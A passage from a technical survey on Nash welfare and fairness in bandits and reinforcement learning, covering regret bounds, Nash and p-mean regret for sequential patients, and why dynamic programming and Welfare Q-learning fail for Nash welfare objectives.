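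$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16}x(1-x) \quad\text{or}\quad \tfrac14 - \tfrac1{16}x(1-x),$$

so the best lottery is 50/50 in the first environment, while in the second it is best to always pull the same arm. The two formulas average exactly 1/4 for every $x$, but the two optimal values average $1/4+1/128$. Any learner therefore loses at least 1/128 per round in one of the environments, or about 7,800 in a million rounds.

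### Why bandit convex optimization does not help

The geometric mean is a concave function of the lottery, and many papers study how to maximize unknown concave functions that change from round to round. In bandit convex optimization, the learner picks a point in a convex set each round and sees only the value of that round's function at that point. Bubeck, Koren and colleagues (2015), in *Bandit Convex Optimization*, proved that regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, is possible when the choice is a single number, such as the probability of playing one of two arms. Lattimore's survey *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) gives a bound of $d^{2.5}\sqrt T$ for $d$-dimensional choices. This bound requires only that the functions be bounded and convex (or concave, when maximizing), so they can be arbitrarily steep.

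These results are consistent with the impossibility proof because they assume different feedback. A learner in bandit convex optimization would see the welfare of its lottery, which in the two-arm example is $\sqrt x$ when only arm 1 would reward agent 1. At $x=0.2$, this welfare averages 0.524 in environment A and 0.558 in B, so a few thousand rounds would be enough to distinguish them. The bandit learner instead draws one arm from the lottery and sees that arm's rewards, whose welfare averages 0.48 in both environments.

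This difference wouldn't matter for a linear objective, because the reward from a randomly drawn arm is an unbiased estimate of the lottery's expected reward. It matters for a curved objective, because averaging the square roots of the rewards gives a different result from taking the square root of their average. The feedback that bandit convex optimization requires is also unrealistic here, because the learner would need to know the rewards of both arms to observe the welfare of a 20/80 lottery in a single round.

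### What full information makes possible

With full information, the learner sees the reward every arm would have given, so it can calculate the welfare any lottery over the arms would have produced. The steepness of the welfare function is still a problem, because standard methods for online convex optimization require a bounded slope.

Zhang and colleagues use a method called follow-the-regularized-leader. Let $g_t$ be the slope of round $t$'s welfare with respect to the arm probabilities, measured at the lottery $\pi_t$ that the learner used. In each round, the learner chooses the lottery that minimizes

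$$-\sum_{s<t}\langle g_s, \pi\rangle + \frac1\eta\,\psi(\pi).$$

The first part gives more weight to arms that would have raised welfare in the past. The regularizer $\psi$ keeps the lottery from changing too abruptly, and a smaller $\eta$ slows these changes further. Because welfare is concave, the loss in a round is at most $\langle g_t,\pi^\star-\pi_t\rangle$, so it is enough to bound the regret for these linear functions.

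The choice of regularizer solves the problem of steepness. With the log barrier, $\psi(\pi) = -\sum_j\log\pi_j$, the regret is at most about

$$\frac{K\log T}{\eta} + \eta\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{j=1}^K \pi_{t,j}^2\,g_{t,j}^2 .$$

Each slope is multiplied by the probability of its arm, and this weighted measure, called a local norm, stays small even when the slope is very large. Raising one agent's reward never lowers welfare, so no $g_{t,j}$ is negative, and the inner sum is at most $\big(\sum_j\pi_{t,j}g_{t,j}\big)^2$. By concavity, $\sum_j\pi_{t,j}g_{t,j}$ is at most the welfare of $\pi_t$ minus the welfare of giving everyone nothing, and this difference is at most 1. With ten agents, for example, nine might get 1 from every arm while the tenth gets 1 only from an arm played with probability $10^{-6}$. The slope for that arm is about 25,000, but multiplying it by the probability gives only 0.025.

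The second term of the bound is at most $\eta T$. With $\eta = \sqrt{K\log T/T}$, the regret is at most about $2\sqrt{KT\log T}$, or 10,500 for two arms and a million rounds. The bound doesn't depend on the number of agents. The proof works for any concave welfare function that never falls when an agent's reward rises. Examples are the sum and the generalized Gini function, with rewards scaled to keep welfare between 0 and 1. The learner has to choose one of these functions in advance, and Zhang and colleagues ask whether a single algorithm could do well on a class of them at once.

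The theorem does not cover the product, which is not always concave. For example, if two agents both get 1 from arm 1 and 0 from arm 2, the product is $x^2$, where $x$ is the probability of playing arm 1. A learner could still get regret of order $\sqrt T$ by using the grid of lotteries from Hossain and colleagues' proof and applying a standard method for choosing among finitely many options. But that grid is far too large to compute with, so the geometric mean is the more practical objective here.

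When there are many more arms than agents, a regularizer based on Tsallis entropy gives a better bound for the geometric mean. For three or more agents it is

$$\psi(\pi) = \frac{1-\sum_j\pi_j^\beta}{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac2N,$$

and for two agents it becomes the negative of ordinary Shannon entropy. The local norm now multiplies the squared slope by $\pi_j^{2-2/N}$ instead of $\pi_j^2$. This is just enough, because the squared slope grows at most like $u_i^{-(2-2/N)}$ when an agent's expected reward $u_i$ is small. The resulting regret is of order $K^{1/2-1/N}\sqrt{NT}$. For 4 agents, 1,000 arms and a million rounds, the constants from the proofs give about 28,000, compared with 235,000 for the log barrier.

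All these guarantees are for welfare computed from each round's actual rewards. They do not extend to arms with fixed mean rewards when regret is computed from those means. In that setting, the arm that almost never gives a reward forces regret of order $T^{(N-1)/N}$, even if the learner sees every arm's rewards in every round. The two results are compatible because that arm gives a reward only about once in the whole run, so when welfare is computed from actual rewards, a learner that misses the arm loses almost nothing.

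### When regret is only logarithmic

Under full information, regret can be much smaller still if some agents don't care which arm the learner pulls. Suppose that in every round at least $M$ of the $N$ agents would get the same reward from every arm. They need not be the same agents each time, and the reward may differ between agents and rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that regret is then of order

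$$\frac{N-M}{M}\,K\log T.$$

With ten agents, one of them indifferent, and two arms, the bound from their proof is about 270 in a million rounds.

Indifferent agents help because they make welfare more curved. If all ten agents have identical rewards, the geometric mean equals the expected reward of any one of them. This is linear in the lottery, and regret of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable for linear objectives. If one agent is indifferent and gets 1 from every arm while the other nine have identical rewards, welfare is the nine agents' shared expected reward raised to the power 0.9, which curves downwards. In general, when an agent is indifferent, the curvature in the direction of the slope is at least proportional to the slope squared, a property called exp-concavity.

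The algorithm is exponentially weighted online optimization, which Hazan and colleagues introduced in 2007. It averages over all lotteries, giving exponentially more weight to those with higher total welfare so far. Zhang and colleagues chose it over the better-known online Newton step because that method needs a limit on the slope.

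## Nash welfare across rounds, where each round serves a different person

In a clinical trial, each round affects a different person. A doctor gives patient $t$ one of $K$ drugs and sees how well it works before treating patient $t+1$. A learner with low average regret may still give the first patients useless drugs, because later patients' gains offset this in the total. Barman and colleagues proposed Nash regret in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*. It takes the geometric mean over patients, which penalizes such trade-offs more heavily.

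Drug $i$ has the same mean reward $\mu_i$ for every patient. Let $m_t = \mathbb{E}[\mu_{I_t}]$ be patient $t$'s expected reward before the trial starts. Nash regret is then $\mu^\star - \big(\prod_t m_t\big)^{1/T}$. This is a loss per patient, whereas regret for standing agents is a total, so a Nash regret of order $\sqrt{K/T}$ corresponds to a total of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

Suppose drug 1 works for 90% of patients and drug 2 for 1%. Two schedules for 100 patients each give drug 2 to 20 patients on average:

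| Schedule | Average of $m_t$ | Geometric mean of $m_t$ | Nash regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 2 for the first 20 patients, then drug 1 | 0.722 | 0.366 | 0.534 |
| A coin flip for each of the first 40, then drug 1 | 0.722 | 0.685 | 0.215 |

Average regret is 0.178 for both. Nash regret is much higher for the first schedule, which leaves 20 identifiable patients with almost no chance.

If the same ten people instead received all 100 treatments, and the drugs worked equally well for each of them, each person would expect 72.2 successes under either schedule, because her later rounds would make up for the early ones. The regret for standing agents would therefore be 17.8 under both schedules.

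Nash regret also does not account for the conflict that makes lotteries necessary for standing agents, so it protects people who arrive early but not people with unusual needs. Suppose 40% of patients respond only to drug 1 and 60% only to drug 2, and nobody can tell the two groups apart in advance. The drugs have mean rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, so always giving drug 2 has a Nash regret of zero, even though it never helps the 40% who need drug 1.

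### Why ordinary UCB fails

An ordinary UCB algorithm pulls the arm with the largest value of $\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{2\log T/n_i}$. Barman and colleagues constructed a two-arm problem in which this algorithm's Nash regret is at least $1-1/T$, almost the worst possible value. One arm always gives a reward of 1, and the other does so with probability $(2e)^{-T}$, which in practice means never.

With 1,000 patients, UCB pulls the useless arm only 12 times, which lowers the average reward by 0.012. But since one arm always gives a reward and the other never does, nothing random influences the algorithm's choices, and the same 12 patients get the useless drug in practically every run. Their expected rewards are so close to zero that the geometric mean for all 1,000 patients falls below $1/T$. Shuffling the arms' labels beforehand would protect only the first two patients, because after one pull of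 each arm the rewards show which arm is better and the schedule is fixed again.

Running an ordinary algorithm on the logarithms of the rewards doesn't help either. The logarithm of a reward near zero can be arbitrarily negative, and standard regret bounds apply only to rewards in a limited range.

### Random exploration and relative errors

Barman and colleagues' remedy is to start by picking arms uniformly at random. Each patient in this phase gets the best drug with probability $1/K$, so her expected reward is at least $\mu^\star/K$. If a fraction $f$ of all patients are in this phase and the rest get the best drug, the geometric mean of expected rewards is at least $\mu^\star K^{-f}$. With ten drugs and 5% of patients in this phase, this bound is about $0.89\mu^\star$.

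Their algorithm explores for $16\sqrt{KT\log T/\log K}$ rounds, then pulls the arm with the highest Nash confidence bound,

$$\hat\mu_i + 4\sqrt{\frac{\hat\mu_i\log T}{n_i}}.$$

The margin shrinks when the observed average is small, as in Zhang and colleagues' algorithm for standing agents. The margin comes from a multiplicative concentration inequality, which bounds the error in an average relative to the true mean.

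The proof needs to bound relative errors because the geometric mean depends on the ratios $\mu_i/\mu^\star$. With the usual additive inequality, the error after $n$ pulls is about $\sqrt{\log T/n}$, so making it small compared with $\mu^\star$ takes about $\log T/(\mu^\star)^2$ pulls. The multiplicative inequality reduces the error to about $\sqrt{\mu^\star\log T/n}$, so about $\log T/\mu^\star$ pulls are enough.

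Regret cannot exceed $\mu^\star$, so the proof only has to cover problems where $\mu^\star$ is at least about $\sqrt{K/T}$. At that threshold, leaving out logarithms, the additive inequality requires $T/K$ pulls of each arm, which would take up the whole run. The multiplicative inequality requires $\sqrt{T/K}$ pulls of each arm, or $\sqrt{KT}$ in total, but it applies only to rewards that are bounded and nonnegative.

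The resulting Nash regret is of order $\sqrt{K\log K\log T/T}$. A variant that keeps exploring until some arm's observed rewards add up to a set amount improves this to

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\log T}{T}}.$$

A further version does not need to know $T$, at the cost of another factor of $\log T$.

No algorithm can do much better. Average regret has a known lower bound of order $\sqrt{K/T}$, and Nash regret is at least as large because the geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. The slow rate for the geometric mean over standing agents does not appear here, even though the geometric mean now has $T$ factors. That rate came from an agent who could get at most about $1/T$ from any arm while everyone else got 1. Here everyone has the same mean rewards, so if the best arm's mean reward is only $1/T$, regret is at most $1/T$.

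The constants are large, however. With ten drugs, the fixed-length exploration phase takes up the entire trial unless there are more than about 10,300 patients. With a million patients, it lasts about 124,000 rounds, and the proven bound on Nash regret is about 0.8. For the variant with the better rate, the bound falls below 1 only with more than a billion patients.

### Letting the data end the exploration phase

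Sarkar and colleagues (2025) showed that ordinary UCB is nearly optimal for Nash regret after a suitable exploration phase. Their algorithm, Welfarist-UCB, first pulls the arms in random order, reshuffling after each pass. It switches to UCB once some arm's mean is clearly positive and that arm has been pulled often enough that the additive error is small compared with the mean. For noise of a fixed size, the exploration phase takes about $K\log T/(\mu^\star)^2$ rounds.

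The phase is long only when even the best arm is poor, and then patients have little to lose. While the learner explores, each patient's expected reward falls by at most a factor of $K$, so exploration costs about $\mu^\star\log K$ times the fraction of rounds it takes up. This comes to

$$\frac{K\log K\log T}{\mu^\star\, T}.$$

If $\mu^\star$ is above $\sqrt{K\log K\log T/T}$, this loss is below that value. Otherwise, regret is at most that value, because regret cannot exceed $\mu^\star$.

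With ten arms, a million rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the stopping rule ends exploration after about 38,000 rounds if the best arm's mean reward is 0.5. If that mean is 0.1, exploration lasts about 960,000 rounds, so most patients get a randomly chosen drug.

Welfarist-UCB works for sub-Gaussian rewards, whose extreme values are no more likely than those of a normal distribution with a given spread. Individual rewards can therefore be negative, as when a generally helpful drug has bad side effects in one patient, but each arm's mean must be non-negative. The algorithm requires $T$ and the spread as inputs.

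### Stricter averages

*p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (Krishna, John and colleagues, 2024) replaced the geometric mean over rounds with the $p$-mean. Nash regret is the case $p=0$, and negative values of $p$ put more weight on the worst-treated patients.

Their algorithm, Explore-then-UCB, also explores at random before running ordinary UCB, but the exploration lasts a fixed number of rounds. To make this work, they assume that every arm's mean exceeds a threshold that falls slowly as $T$ grows. With two arms and a million rounds, the threshold is still above 1, so no arm can meet it when rewards lie between 0 and 1, although they call the assumption mild. Sarkar and colleagues removed this assumption.

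For $p$ between 0 and 1, both algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt{K/T}$, up to logarithms. For negative $p$, the bound for Explore-then-UCB is of order $K^{3/4}T^{-1/4}$ down to $p=-1$ and $K^{1/2}T^{-1/(4|p|)}$ below that. Welfarist-UCB keeps the rate of $1/\sqrt T$, but its bound grows quickly with the number of arms:

$$\frac{K^{(|p|+1)/2}}{\sqrt T}.$$

For negative $p$, the $p$-mean averages $m_t^{\,p}$, which is large when $m_t$ is small. A patient whose expected reward is $\mu^\star/K$ adds $K^{|p|}$ times as much to the sum as one whose expected reward is $\mu^\star$. With ten arms and $p=-2$, each patient in the exploration phase can count as much as 100 patients who get the best drug.

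Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, determined how much of this growth is unavoidable. They proved that, with at least eight arms, every algorithm has regret of at least order

$$\sqrt{\frac{K^{\max(1,|p|)}}{T}}$$

on some problem. In their construction, one arm has a positive mean $\mu$, and all the others have mean 0. At first the learner can only guess, so on average over the possible positions of the good arm, its chance of pulling that arm is $1/K$. The information it can gain in a round is at most proportional to this chance. Raising the chance from $1/K$ to $2/K$ therefore takes on the order of $1/\mu^2$ rounds, however many arms there are, and each of these rounds carries a weight of about $K^{|p|}$. Uniform exploration is more expensive because it keeps the chance at $1/K$ for about $K/\mu^2$ rounds.

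The UCB-HARE algorithm puts the arms in random order and gives the arm in place $r$ a share of the exploratory pulls proportional to $1/r$. Once it finds an arm whose mean is clearly positive, it pairs every further exploratory pull with a pull of that arm. By the time the first $r$ arms have had enough pulls, the good arm is among them with probability $r/K$, so the weight of a round falls to about $(K/r)^{|p|}$ long before exploration ends. The regret bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

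The table shows the number of rounds at which each formula falls to 0.1 with ten arms, ignoring constants, logarithms and factors that depend only on $p$. For Nash regret, this takes 1,000 rounds.

| $p$ | Explore-then-UCB | Welfarist-UCB | UCB-HARE and the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | $10^7$ | $10^4$ | $10^3$ |
| −2 | $10^{12}$ | $10^5$ | $10^4$ |
| −4 | $10^{24}$ | $10^7$ | $10^6$ |

The logarithms cancel much of UCB-HARE's advantage when there are few arms. At $p=-2$ with ten arms, its non-uniform schedule reduces the weighted exploration loss from 1,000 to about 450, but this lowers the regret bound by only a third. With 100 arms, the schedule reduces the loss from a million to about 85,000.

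In the limit where welfare becomes the minimum across patients, no learning algorithm can succeed. If one of two drugs always works, the other never does, and nobody knows which is which, the first patient's expected reward is at most 0.5, and later patients' results can't raise the minimum above that.

### Arms described by features

When there are too many arms to try each one, a learner must generalize between them. In a linear bandit, each arm is a vector $x$ of $d$ features, such as the doses in a combination of drugs, and its mean reward is $\langle x,\theta^\star\rangle$ for an unknown vector $\theta^\star$. *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits* (Sawarni, Pal and Barman, 2023) gave the first Nash regret bound for this setting. The bound is of order $d^{5/4}/\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, while the known lower bound grows only linearly in $d$.

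Picking uniformly from infinitely many arms could leave a patient with almost no chance of a good one. The algorithm instead uses the John ellipsoid, the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the convex hull of the arms. The whole hull fits inside a copy of this ellipsoid enlarged $d$ times around its centre $c$. If $x^\star$ is the best arm, the point $c-(x^\star-c)/d$ therefore lies in the ellipsoid and has a non-negative mean reward, like every mixture of arms. Rearranging gives

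$$\langle c,\theta^\star\rangle \ge \frac{\langle x^\star,\theta^\star\rangle}{d+1}.$$

Some set of at most $d+1$ arms, drawn with suitable probabilities, averages to $c$, so a patient who gets a random draw from this set has an expected reward of at least $1/(d+1)$ of the best possible. These arms may reveal little about $\theta^\star$, so in each exploration round the algorithm flips a coin to choose between a draw from this safe mixture and an arm from a set chosen to be informative.

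Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026), in *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits*, kept this exploration method but chose when to stop it based on the data, as in Welfarist-UCB. Their FairLinBandit algorithm can then use a standard linear bandit method with additive margins. Its Nash regret is of order $d/\sqrt T$, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It also gives the first $p$-mean guarantees for linear bandits, of order $d/\sqrt T$ for $p\ge0$ and $d^{1+|p|/2}/\sqrt T$ for a fixed negative $p$. Like Welfarist-UCB, it allows negative individual rewards, whereas the 2023 analysis required non-negative ones.

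### Judging a single run

All of these definitions compute each patient's expected reward over all possible runs of the trial and only then form the geometric mean. Ghosh objects that a trial happens once. His trajectory-wise Nash regret forms the geometric mean within each run and then averages over runs:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{NR}}_T = \mu^\star - \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\prod_{t=1}^T \mu_{I_t}\Big)^{1/T}\Big].$$

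Because the geometric mean is concave, this regret is never smaller than ordinary Nash regret. Barman and colleagues had defined it in an appendix and noted that part of their analysis covers it. They preferred ordinary Nash regret because it assesses each patient's prospects in advance.

The change removes nearly all the benefit of the coin flips in the example. The geometric mean stays at 0.366 for the schedule that gives drug 2 to the first 20 patients, but falls from 0.685 to 0.370 for the schedule with 40 coin flips. About 20 patients get the nearly useless drug under either schedule, and the trajectory-wise measure does not count the chance they had of getting the other one.

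The geometric mean of a single run depends only on how many patients got each drug, not on who they were or how the learner assigned the drugs. Someone who thinks a fair chance matters has reason to keep the original definition, while the trajectory-wise version suits someone who cares only about the treatments patients actually get.

Judging single runs also requires a stronger assumption. If a learner tries an arm with mean 0 even once, the geometric mean of that run is 0, and a learner that never tries an arm may miss the best one. Ghosh therefore assumes that every mean is at least some $\mu_{\min}>0$, which the learner need not know. His algorithm, RR-NCB, pulls the arms in a fixed rotation until one has accumulated enough reward, then uses Nash confidence bounds. It needs no random exploration, because randomization no longer protects anyone. Its trajectory-wise regret is of order

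$$\sqrt{\frac{K\log T}{T}} + \frac{K\log T\,\log(1/\mu_{\min})}{T}.$$

So the main rate for Nash regret still holds, but only with the positive floor. A similar bound holds for the regret of an individual run with probability at least $1-\delta$, with $\log(KT/\delta)$ in place of $\log T$. Ghosh also states a lower bound that would hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ and grow without limit as $\delta$ shrinks. This cannot be right as written, since regret never exceeds 1.

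The floor makes the problem much easier than the original one. For an arm with mean $\mu_i$, the logarithm of $\mu^\star/\mu_i$ is a convex function of the gap $\mu^\star-\mu_i$, so it lies below the straight line that joins its values at the smallest and largest possible gaps. It follows that in every run of any algorithm,

$$\mu^\star - \Big(\prod_{t=1}^T\mu_{I_t}\Big)^{1/T} \le \frac{\mu^\star\log(\mu^\star/\mu_{\min})}{\mu^\star-\mu_{\min}}\Big(\mu^\star-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mu_{I_t}\Big).$$

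With a best mean of 0.9 and a floor of 0.1, a run's Nash regret is at most 2.5 times its average regret. Ordinary UCB therefore has the right rate when the floor is fixed. RR-NCB's advantage is that a low floor affects only the part of its bound that falls as $1/T$.

Even the trajectory-wise measure uses the success rate of the drug each patient got, rather than whether the patient recovered. Barman and colleagues rejected a version based on actual rewards because a single reward of 0 makes the geometric mean 0, even if the learner always pulls the best arm. If that arm is a drug that works for 90% of patients, the chance that it works for every patient in a group of 100 is about 0.003%.

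## Why standard dynamic programming fails for Nash welfare

For a single agent, planning in a known MDP is easy because of a principle due to the mathematician Richard Bellman. Whatever an optimal policy does first, its remaining decisions must be optimal for the state that results. A planner can therefore start at the last step and work backwards:

$$V_h(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s') \Big].$$

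Here $V_h(s)$ is the highest expected reward obtainable from state $s$ at step $h$ onwards, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. This method, dynamic programming, needs only one number for each state and step. It can ignore rewards from earlier steps, because they add the same amount to every option. It can also ignore what the policy does in states that this run never reaches, because those rewards are added to the total separately.

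Nash welfare is not a sum, so both shortcuts can fail. Which one fails depends on whether the planner averages over runs before or after applying the welfare function. Call agent $i$'s total reward in one run her return, $R_i$, and let $G$ be the geometric mean. The two possible objectives are

$$\underbrace{G\big(\mathbb{E}R_1,\dots,\mathbb{E}R_N\big)}_{\text{welfare of expected returns}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,G\big(R_1,\dots,R_N\big)}_{\text{expected welfare of returns}}.$$

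Expected welfare is never greater than the welfare of expected returns, because the geometric mean is concave. Mandal and Gan use the welfare of expected returns, while *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses expected welfare. Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning, where each agent's reward is one objective, usually calls the welfare of expected returns "scalarized expected return" and expected welfare "expected scalarized return".

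### A choice that depends on the other side of a coin

Suppose a fair coin sends each run left or right. On the right, agent A always gets a reward of 1. On the left, the policy chooses whether A or B gets a reward of 1. Let $y$ be the probability that it chooses B.

Taken alone, the left state gives A an expected reward of $1-y$ and B an expected reward of $y$, so the Nash-optimal choice there is 50/50. Over the whole run, however, A expects $1-y/2$ and B expects $y/2$:

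| Rule on the left | A expects | B expects | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Always pay B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

A planner working backwards would give the reward to A or B with equal probability in the left state, for a Nash welfare of 0.43. The best policy there is to always give the reward to B, because A already gets it when the coin flip leads to the right state.

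Conditioning on a run's history doesn't help, because the history of a run that has gone left contains nothing about the right-hand side, yet the best choice depends on what would have happened there. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a similar problem with a threshold in place of Nash welfare. The goal is to finish as fast as possible while keeping the average score on another objective at 0.88 or more, and the learner adds the rewards so far to its estimates of future ones. But every run that reaches the second state has earned exactly zero by then, whichever route it took, so the accumulated reward gives no information about how many runs failed on the way.

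The example also shows that the planner has to commit to its initial policy. If it recalculated the best policy after the coin came up left, it would switch to 50/50. A planner that recalculates every time gets 0.43 instead of 0.50, although each recalculation looks like an improvement.

### Choosing for all states at once

The remedy is to choose the policy for every state together. As in a bandit, the logarithm makes this a convex problem, now with the occupancy measure $q_h(s,a)$ as the unknown. Let $\rho(s)$ be the probability of starting in state $s$, and let $z$ and $b$ stand for the state and action at the previous step. The programme is

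$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{q\ge 0}\ & \sum_{i=1}^N \log\Big(\sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)\Big)\\
\text{subject to}\ & \sum_a q_1(s,a) = \rho(s) \quad\text{for every } s,\\
& \sum_{z,b} P(s\mid z,b)\,q_{h-1}(z,b) = \sum_a q_h(s,a) \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } h\ge 2.
\end{aligned}$$

The flow-conservation constraints require the probability of being in a state to equal the total probability of entering it from the previous step. In the coin example, the probabilities of "left, pay A" and "left, pay B" must add up to 0.5. The constraints are all linear, so standard solvers find the best policy in polynomial time, as they do the best lottery in a bandit.

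The programme is also small. It has one variable for each combination of step, state and action, so 20 steps, 100 states and 5 actions give 10,000 variables. The Nash objective is nonlinear and needs a convex solver, although Mandal and Gan say that linear programming suffices for all their objectives. It does suffice for the minimum and the Gini function.

Dynamic programming can fail to find the Nash-optimal policy $\pi^\star$ even with the right weights on the agents' rewards. The inequality behind the $1/N$ guarantee implies that $\pi^\star$ also maximizes a weighted sum of rewards, in which agent $i$'s weight is $1/V_i(\pi^\star)$. A planner does not have these weights at the start, because they depend on the solution. Other policies can also tie with $\pi^\star$ under these weights. In the coin example, both agents expect 0.5 at the optimum, so both have a weight of 2. Paying A and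 paying B on the left then look equally good, but paying B gives the best possible welfare, while paying A gives zero because B never gets anything.

In the bandit with camps of four and six, the correct weights also make the two arms tie, although only the 40/60 lottery is optimal. For a sum of rewards, some deterministic policy is always optimal, because a linear function on the set of occupancy measures reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. A curved function can have its maximum between corners, and then no choice of weights determines how to randomize.

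Little randomization is necessary, though. Fixing the expected returns of $N-1$ agents adds $N-1$ linear constraints to the flow constraints, and by a standard result in linear programming, each added constraint allows one more non-zero variable. Some optimal policy therefore uses at most $N-1$ more actions than a deterministic policy. With two agents, this policy randomizes between two actions in at most one state at one step.

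Memory, by contrast, does not help with this objective. For any policy that depends on the whole history of the run, there is another that depends only on the current state and step and has the same occupancy measure, so every agent's expected return is the same under both.

### A choice that depends on who has already been paid

Now suppose the coin flip determines whether A or B receives a reward, and the policy then chooses one of them to reward. The state is the same after either flip, so the policy's choice can depend on who was rewarded first only if the policy has memory.

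| Rule for the second payment | Expected returns of A and B | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 50/50 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whoever was not paid before | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the payments go to different agents, both returns are 1 and so is their geometric mean. If both go to the same agent, the geometric mean is 0. A policy without memory pays different agents only half the time, whatever probabilities it uses, so its expected geometric mean cannot exceed 0.5. A policy with memory can get 1 in every run. The welfare of expected returns is the same in the last two rows, even though the 50/50 rule leaves one agent with nothing in half of all runs.

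This is the two-agent case of a construction by Fan and colleagues. With $n$ agents, one agent chosen at random receives 1, and the policy then picks one agent to leave out and gives 1 to everyone else. The best choice is to leave out the agent who already received 1. A policy that depends only on the current state does this with probability $1/n$, so its expected welfare is at best $1/n$, compared with 1 for a policy with memory. If it leaves out an agent at random, each agent's expected return is still 1.

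When the objective is expected welfare, memory is therefore valuable but randomization is unnecessary. If a policy picks between two plans at random, its expected welfare is the average of theirs, which can never exceed that of the better plan. So there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic, provided it can use memory.

### Why expected welfare is hard to maximize

The need for memory is a smaller difficulty than computational hardness. Fan and colleagues prove that maximizing expected Nash welfare is computationally hard even in a deterministic environment. Their proof translates the problem of distributing $m$ indivisible items among $n$ agents, where agent $i$ values item $j$ at $u_{i,j}$, into an MDP. In state $j$, action $i$ gives item $j$ to agent $i$, who receives a reward of $u_{i,j}$, and the process then moves to the next item.

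Every deterministic policy in this MDP corresponds to an allocation of the items that has the same Nash welfare as the policy. An algorithm that finds nearly optimal policies would therefore also find nearly optimal allocations. Earlier work showed that getting within some constant factor above 1 of the best allocation is NP-hard, so getting within that factor of the best policy is NP-hard too.

The MDP is small by the standards of reinforcement learning, with only $m$ states and $n$ actions, and the policy needs no memory because each state comes up exactly once. The problem is still hard because each item must go entirely to one agent. Suppose two agents both value five items at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. Giving each item in turn to whoever has less so far produces totals of 7 and 5, with a product of 35. The best allocation gives one agent both 3s and the other all three 2s, for a product of 36.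 With many items, even deciding whether an equal split exists is NP-hard.

The welfare of expected returns avoids this because a lottery can divide each item's expected value between the agents. A coin flip for every item gives both agents an expected total of 6, the same as the best allocation, without the need to find the equal split. However, most runs will give the agents unequal totals.

### Welfare Q-learning

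Fan and colleagues respond to the hardness result with a learning algorithm that is not guaranteed to find an optimal policy. It adapts Q-learning, a standard method for when the transition probabilities are unknown. An ordinary Q-learner keeps a table whose entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, discounted by a factor $\gamma<1$ for each step of delay. After each action, it moves the entry a little towards the reward it received plus $\gamma$ times the largest entry for the next state.

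In Welfare Q-learning, each entry is a list of $n$ numbers, one estimate per agent. When the learner arrives in state $s'$ after receiving the rewards $r$, it finds the action $a^\star$ whose entry there has the highest welfare, and updates

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^\star) - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. To choose an action after $c$ steps, it adds in what the agents have already received in this run, $R_{\text{acc}}$, and takes the action that maximizes

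$$W\big(R_{\text{acc}} + \gamma^{c}\, Q(s,a)\big).$$

In the example with two payments, the learner would pay whoever has nothing so far. Apart from occasional random exploration, its behaviour depends on the past only through $R_{\text{acc}}$.

The paper states a theorem that the table converges for every discount factor below 1, and remarks that this holds for any welfare function. It argues that each round of updates is a contraction, meaning that the distance between any two tables shrinks to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value. This is true for ordinary Q-learning, because the maximum of several numbers never changes by more than the largest change in any of them. It can fail when the entries are lists. For example, two actions with the entries $(4,1)$ and $(1,4)$ tie on Nash welfare, so a tiny change in either can switch which list the update copies, and both numbers in the copied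 list then change by about 3.

An MDP with one state and two actions shows that this breaks the theorem for Nash welfare. One action rewards agent A and the other rewards agent B. Suppose the table has settled and "reward A" has the higher welfare. Its entry then describes rewarding A forever, which gives B nothing and has zero welfare. The entry for "reward B" describes rewarding B once and A forever after, which has positive welfare. This contradicts the assumption that "reward A" has the higher welfare, and the same argument rules out the reverse. So no table is stable under the expected updates. In practice the entries might still hover around some average of the two, but the proof doesn't establish that.

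*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) gives a contraction result for a similar operator on lists, for weighted sums of rewards. The result does not extend to curved welfare functions.

When the table does converge, its entries are the returns of a policy that does not depend on the past. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee optimality and treat the entries as rough lower estimates of what is achievable. The learner uses $R_{\text{acc}}$ when it acts, but not when it predicts its own later actions. Suppose B has received 10 and A nothing. The learner can end the run now with another 2 for each agent, or continue to a state that offers either 1 each or 10 for A alone. Without discounting, the table records the continuation as $(1,1)$, because 10 for A alone has zero welfare by itself.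 The learner compares totals of $(2,12)$ with $(1,11)$ and ends the run, with a geometric mean of 4.9. Continuing and then choosing 10 for A would have given both agents a total of 10.

The algorithm beat simpler methods in the paper's simulations, so errors like this aren't necessarily common. But nothing in the paper, including the convergence theorem, bounds how far the algorithm can fall short.

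### Putting past rewards into the state

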